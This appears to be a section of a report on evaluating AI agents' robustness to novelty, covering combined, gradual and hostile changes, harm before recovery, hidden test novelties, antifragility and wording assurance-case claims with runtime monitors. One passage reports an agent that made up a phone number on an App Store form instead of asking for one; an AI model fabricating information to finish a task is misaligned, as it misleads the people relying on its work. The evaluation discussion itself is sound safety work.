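Each SAIL-ON trial contains one sudden, lasting change, whereas Chadwick and colleagues' own example from military history involves several difficulties at once. When NATO bombed Serbian forces in 1999, the Serbian troops were better equipped and more determined than expected. Their missiles and guns forced the aircraft to fly higher, which made targets harder to find, and the troops unexpectedly controlled their radar emissions to avoid detection. NATO also had to deal with bad weather and difficult terrain.

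Testing changes one at a time leaves most combinations untested. Goel and colleagues note that the transformations in NovelGym can be combined into arbitrarily complex environments. Ten possible changes give 1,023 combinations, counting single changes, and thirty give more than a billion. An agent that handles each change alone may still fail when two occur together and one hides the evidence of the other.

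Gradual changes have no clear first instance, so an evaluator cannot tell a prompt detection from a false alarm, and CDT and detection delay lose their meaning. Dietterich warns that budget cuts and staff reductions can slowly move a whole system towards the edge of safety, a change that no simulator in these trials includes. Engineers often optimise a design for cost or weight, which may leave little margin there. Such a system is robust to the hazards they knew about, but a small change in conditions can make it fail in a new way.

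A brief change may be over before the agent responds. When OTACON correctly detected a jump in the resident's routine, it took about two weeks on average to do so. If an illness altered the routine for that long, OTACON might start retraining just as the resident recovered.

An average score is least informative about hostile changes, because an opponent can search for the agent's weaknesses. If an agent copes with 95% of changes, an opponent who can try 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance of finding at least one that defeats it, and can then use that one every time. Holder and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to anticipate as adversaries use AI to find weaknesses. Testing against this threat requires an active attacker with stated limits on time and attempts.

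### Harm before recovery

An agent can get an excellent recovery score even if it causes a disaster before it adapts. Suppose two agents each run a pumping station that earns $1,000 a day in normal operation, and a new kind of valve fault appears.

Agent A keeps operating as before. On the first day it pumps nothing useful and floods a neighbouring property, which costs $500,000. It declares novelty on the second day and runs at full output for the remaining 99 days of the trial. Agent B declares novelty on the first day, shuts the station for 20 days and then runs it at 80% of normal output for 80 days.

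| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Novel days before detection | 1 | 0 |
| INRP (first 10 days) | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| ONRP (all 100 days) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Final output as a share of normal | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Net result after 100 days | −$401,000 | +$64,000 |

Agent A looks better on every recovery score, and its detection delay is only a day longer. It would still need another 401 days at full output to make up for the losses from the flood. If the flood had killed someone, no amount of later output could make up for the death.

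Simulations can hide this kind of loss by starting each instance afresh. Suppose the force in Chadwick and colleagues' missile scenario had only four aircraft and lost one on every mission. An agent that needed five missions to notice the longer range would run out of aircraft before it could recover.

*Preparing for Black Swans* (2024) argues that existing work on robustness and continual learning does not fully address the size of wrong decisions. Evaluators could at least report the largest single loss, the total loss before detection and the share of trials with an irreversible failure. Chadwick and colleagues already plan to count friendly casualties separately from mission success.

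Even a careful count of harm can miss a close call. Dietterich imagines a driverless car that must stay two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car records that it kept its distance. Evaluators would find the fault only by asking what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Holder and colleagues consider it essential to keep the novelties secret, but concede that this makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results. Reviewers who cannot see a novelty cannot check whether it was new to the agent, whether it came into play or whether its "hard" label was reasonable. Agent designers have the same difficulty, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found when they tried to explain their Monopoly agent's worst results.

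Evaluators can lessen this drawback by releasing the novelties after the test. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the files before the test starts, a short code that would no longer match the files if anyone changed them. Reviewers could then check that the released novelties were the ones used and rerun the test. The hash would not show whether someone had leaked the files to a designer, so the evaluators would also need a record of who had access. The next test would need new novelties after the release.

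### Fixed strategies in changed games

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* tests how far results depend on the choice of novelty. Its agents never adapt, so any change in their scores comes from the game. Thirty of them play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The novelties in this game are 20 new sets of payoffs. Another ten agents play two-player poker under five rule changes, such as swapping the players' hands before they show their cards.

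The study measures an agent's robustness as its average score against all the other agents under a novelty. It measures a novelty's global impact as the average absolute change in score across all pairings of agents.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the scores of 27 of the 30 agents changed significantly at the 1% level when the payoffs were varied. Agents that always cooperate or always betray had scores ranging from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the payoffs. An evaluator who happened to choose payoffs that reward cooperation would have called the cooperator robust. The score of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, varied much less. Multiplying every payoff by 100 did not affect any agent's score.

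The scores are shares that add up to 1 in every pairing, so the average across all agents is always 0.5, even if a novelty hurts everyone. In one set of payoffs, both players get 60 points if they make the same choice and 20,000 if they make different ones. The study treats the choice of strategy as irrelevant here because every agent scores 0.5, but two agents that always made different choices would each earn over 300 times as much as two that always made the same one.

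In poker, the agent that plays at random had the highest average robustness. The study suggests that rule changes can do little damage to a strategy with no pattern. But the random player was already strong before the changes, taking about 76% of the money from one of the more sophisticated agents, and the robustness score does not subtract that earlier performance. After the first shared cards appear, six of its nine opponents also fold if the other player bets everything, which the random player sometimes does. Its high score may reflect how its opponents play more than its ability to withstand change.

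The researchers could not predict how an untested novelty would affect a strategy without running the tournament. This is the most relevant result for certification because an evaluator needs such predictions to extend a score to untested changes.

### Agents that improve with each surprise

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile rather than merely robust. Their example is the immune system, which withstands an adverse event, adapts quickly and gets better at handling such events.

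*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a definition that distinguishes antifragility from similar terms. Disorder harms a fragile system but neither harms nor benefits a robust one. A resilient system adapts to disorder and stays the same, while an antifragile system benefits from it. According to the white paper, no AI model was known to be antifragile in this sense in 2021.

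SAIL-ON's scores cannot show antifragility, because each agent returned to its original state after every trial. A higher score is also not evidence of antifragility if the novelty made the game easier. To test for it, an evaluator could give one copy of the agent ten different novelties in a row without a reset, and give fresh copies one novelty each. If fresh copies pass 60% of instances with the tenth novelty and the experienced copy passes 72%, experience may have raised the pass rate by 12 percentage points. Testing another copy on the tenth novelty after it had spent the same time on normal instances would show how much of that gain came from ordinary practice. The evaluator should repeat the test with the novelties in different orders.

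An antifragile agent would also be harder to certify. *Position* (2025) describes an agent that is designed for disruptions outside its existing bounds and keeps updating its model of the environment. A security system of this kind might analyze attacks that nearly succeeded and add them to its training simulation. After a few such updates, it would no longer be the system the evaluator tested, so the evaluator would have to retest it regularly or also certify the process that updates it.

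### Tests in the real world

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-world" in another sense, to describe long, messy tasks in real settings that researchers judge by studying a few runs closely. It classifies evaluations by five features, none of which is decisive alone: openness, length and complexity, the number of tasks, whether people may help the agent, and whether the results come mainly from reading the agent's logs.

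| | SAIL-ON trials | Kapoor and colleagues' evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Mostly simulated | Usually live services and users |
| Surprises | The evaluator introduces one | They arise by themselves, if at all |
| Runs | Many | One or a few |
| Human help | Labels or feedback in some domains | Allowed for obstacles unrelated to the skill under test |
| Main question | How well does the agent cope on average? | What can the agent do at its best? |

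In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and publish it in Apple's App Store. It took about 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but the researchers attribute only one of these interventions to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000 in total. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had decided.

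The agent completed its task successfully, but the logs showed that it had made up a phone number for a form instead of asking for one. The same problem could affect novelty evaluations, where an agent may keep its score after a change by doing something its users would not accept.

The experiment is weak evidence of robustness, however. Apple raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to respond to a rejection. One success in one attempt is also consistent with a success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a best-case demonstration is little evidence of reliability. They aim to give early warning of what agents can do at all, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how often and how badly it fails.

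A real-world run can still expose obstacles that nobody thought to put in a generator. Evaluators could recreate those obstacles in a simulation and measure detection and recovery over many trials.

### Wording a claim for an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. "The agent is robust to novelty" is too broad a claim for one. For a made-up warehouse system, a claim that the evidence could support might read:

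> In simulated trials, version 2.1 of the agent regained at least 90% of the baseline's normal performance within 20 shifts on 58 of 60 hidden novelties. An independent evaluator drew the novelties at random from version 3 of the generator, and each trial contained one sudden, lasting change. This claim does not cover gradual, brief, combined or hostile changes, or changes the generator cannot produce. In operation, a separate monitor checks the agent every minute. If the monitor raises an alarm or stops responding, the robots brake and wait for a person. Physical limits keep losses below $12,000 an hour, and staff inspect the site every four hours and can stop the robots, so losses cannot exceed $48,000 before someone can step in.

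Each part needs its own evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recovery on 58 of 60 novelties | Full trial records, control trials and a statistical limit on the failure rate (here about 10%, for this generator only) |
| Hidden novelties | A hash published before the test, and a record of who had access |
| Version and setting | Proof that the tested software, sensors and thresholds match those in use |
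| Runtime monitor | Its miss and false-alarm rates, including on novelties the agent itself misses |
| Safe fallback | Trials that trigger it under each type of novelty, and with power, network or sensors failing |
| Limit on losses | Tests of the physical limits, inspection records and a list of the harms included |

The agent's version matters because a change can be novel to one agent and not to another. In an example from Goel and colleagues, flipping an environment's layout is novel to an agent that assumes a fixed layout but may not be to one that navigates with laser sensors. If the developer replaces the sensors, the old results may no longer apply.

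The monitor should not rely entirely on the agent's own perception. Dietterich explains that image classifiers tend to detect novelty by the absence of familiar features, so they would still classify an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant. In one comparison with 80 known and 20 new classes of image, the best of six detection methods had an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A warehouse monitor with its own cameras or weight sensors could catch some changes that the agent's features don't capture.

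The fallback also has to work when the world has changed. If an underwater vehicle's fallback is to motor to the surface, kelp around its propellers would stop both the mission and the fallback. Releasing a weight so that the vehicle floats up would avoid that failure. In the warehouse, braking is safe only if the stopped robot does not block a fire exit.

The limit on losses should hold even if the monitor misses the change. At $12,000 an hour, the robots can cause $200 of damage in the minute between two checks. The claim uses the four-hour inspection interval instead, because nobody can guarantee that the monitor will recognise an unforeseen problem. The limit covers only the listed harms, so an injury to a worker needs separate protection, such as barriers and a maximum speed.

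Dietterich argues that open worlds require more than statistical guarantees, and suggests checking whether a learned model's output changes smoothly with its input. Suppose engineers prove that a robot's steering angle never changes by more than twice the change in its sensor reading. A one-degree sensor error, whatever its cause, can then change the steering by at most two degrees. This guarantee does not depend on a probability distribution, but it does not show that the original steering angle was safe.

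The operator also needs a rule for suspending the claim. Near misses, unexplained alarms and any change outside the tested types should trigger a review, even if the agent recovered. If the review finds that the generator could not have produced the change, the evaluator should add it to the next test, and the operator should tighten the limits until the results are available.
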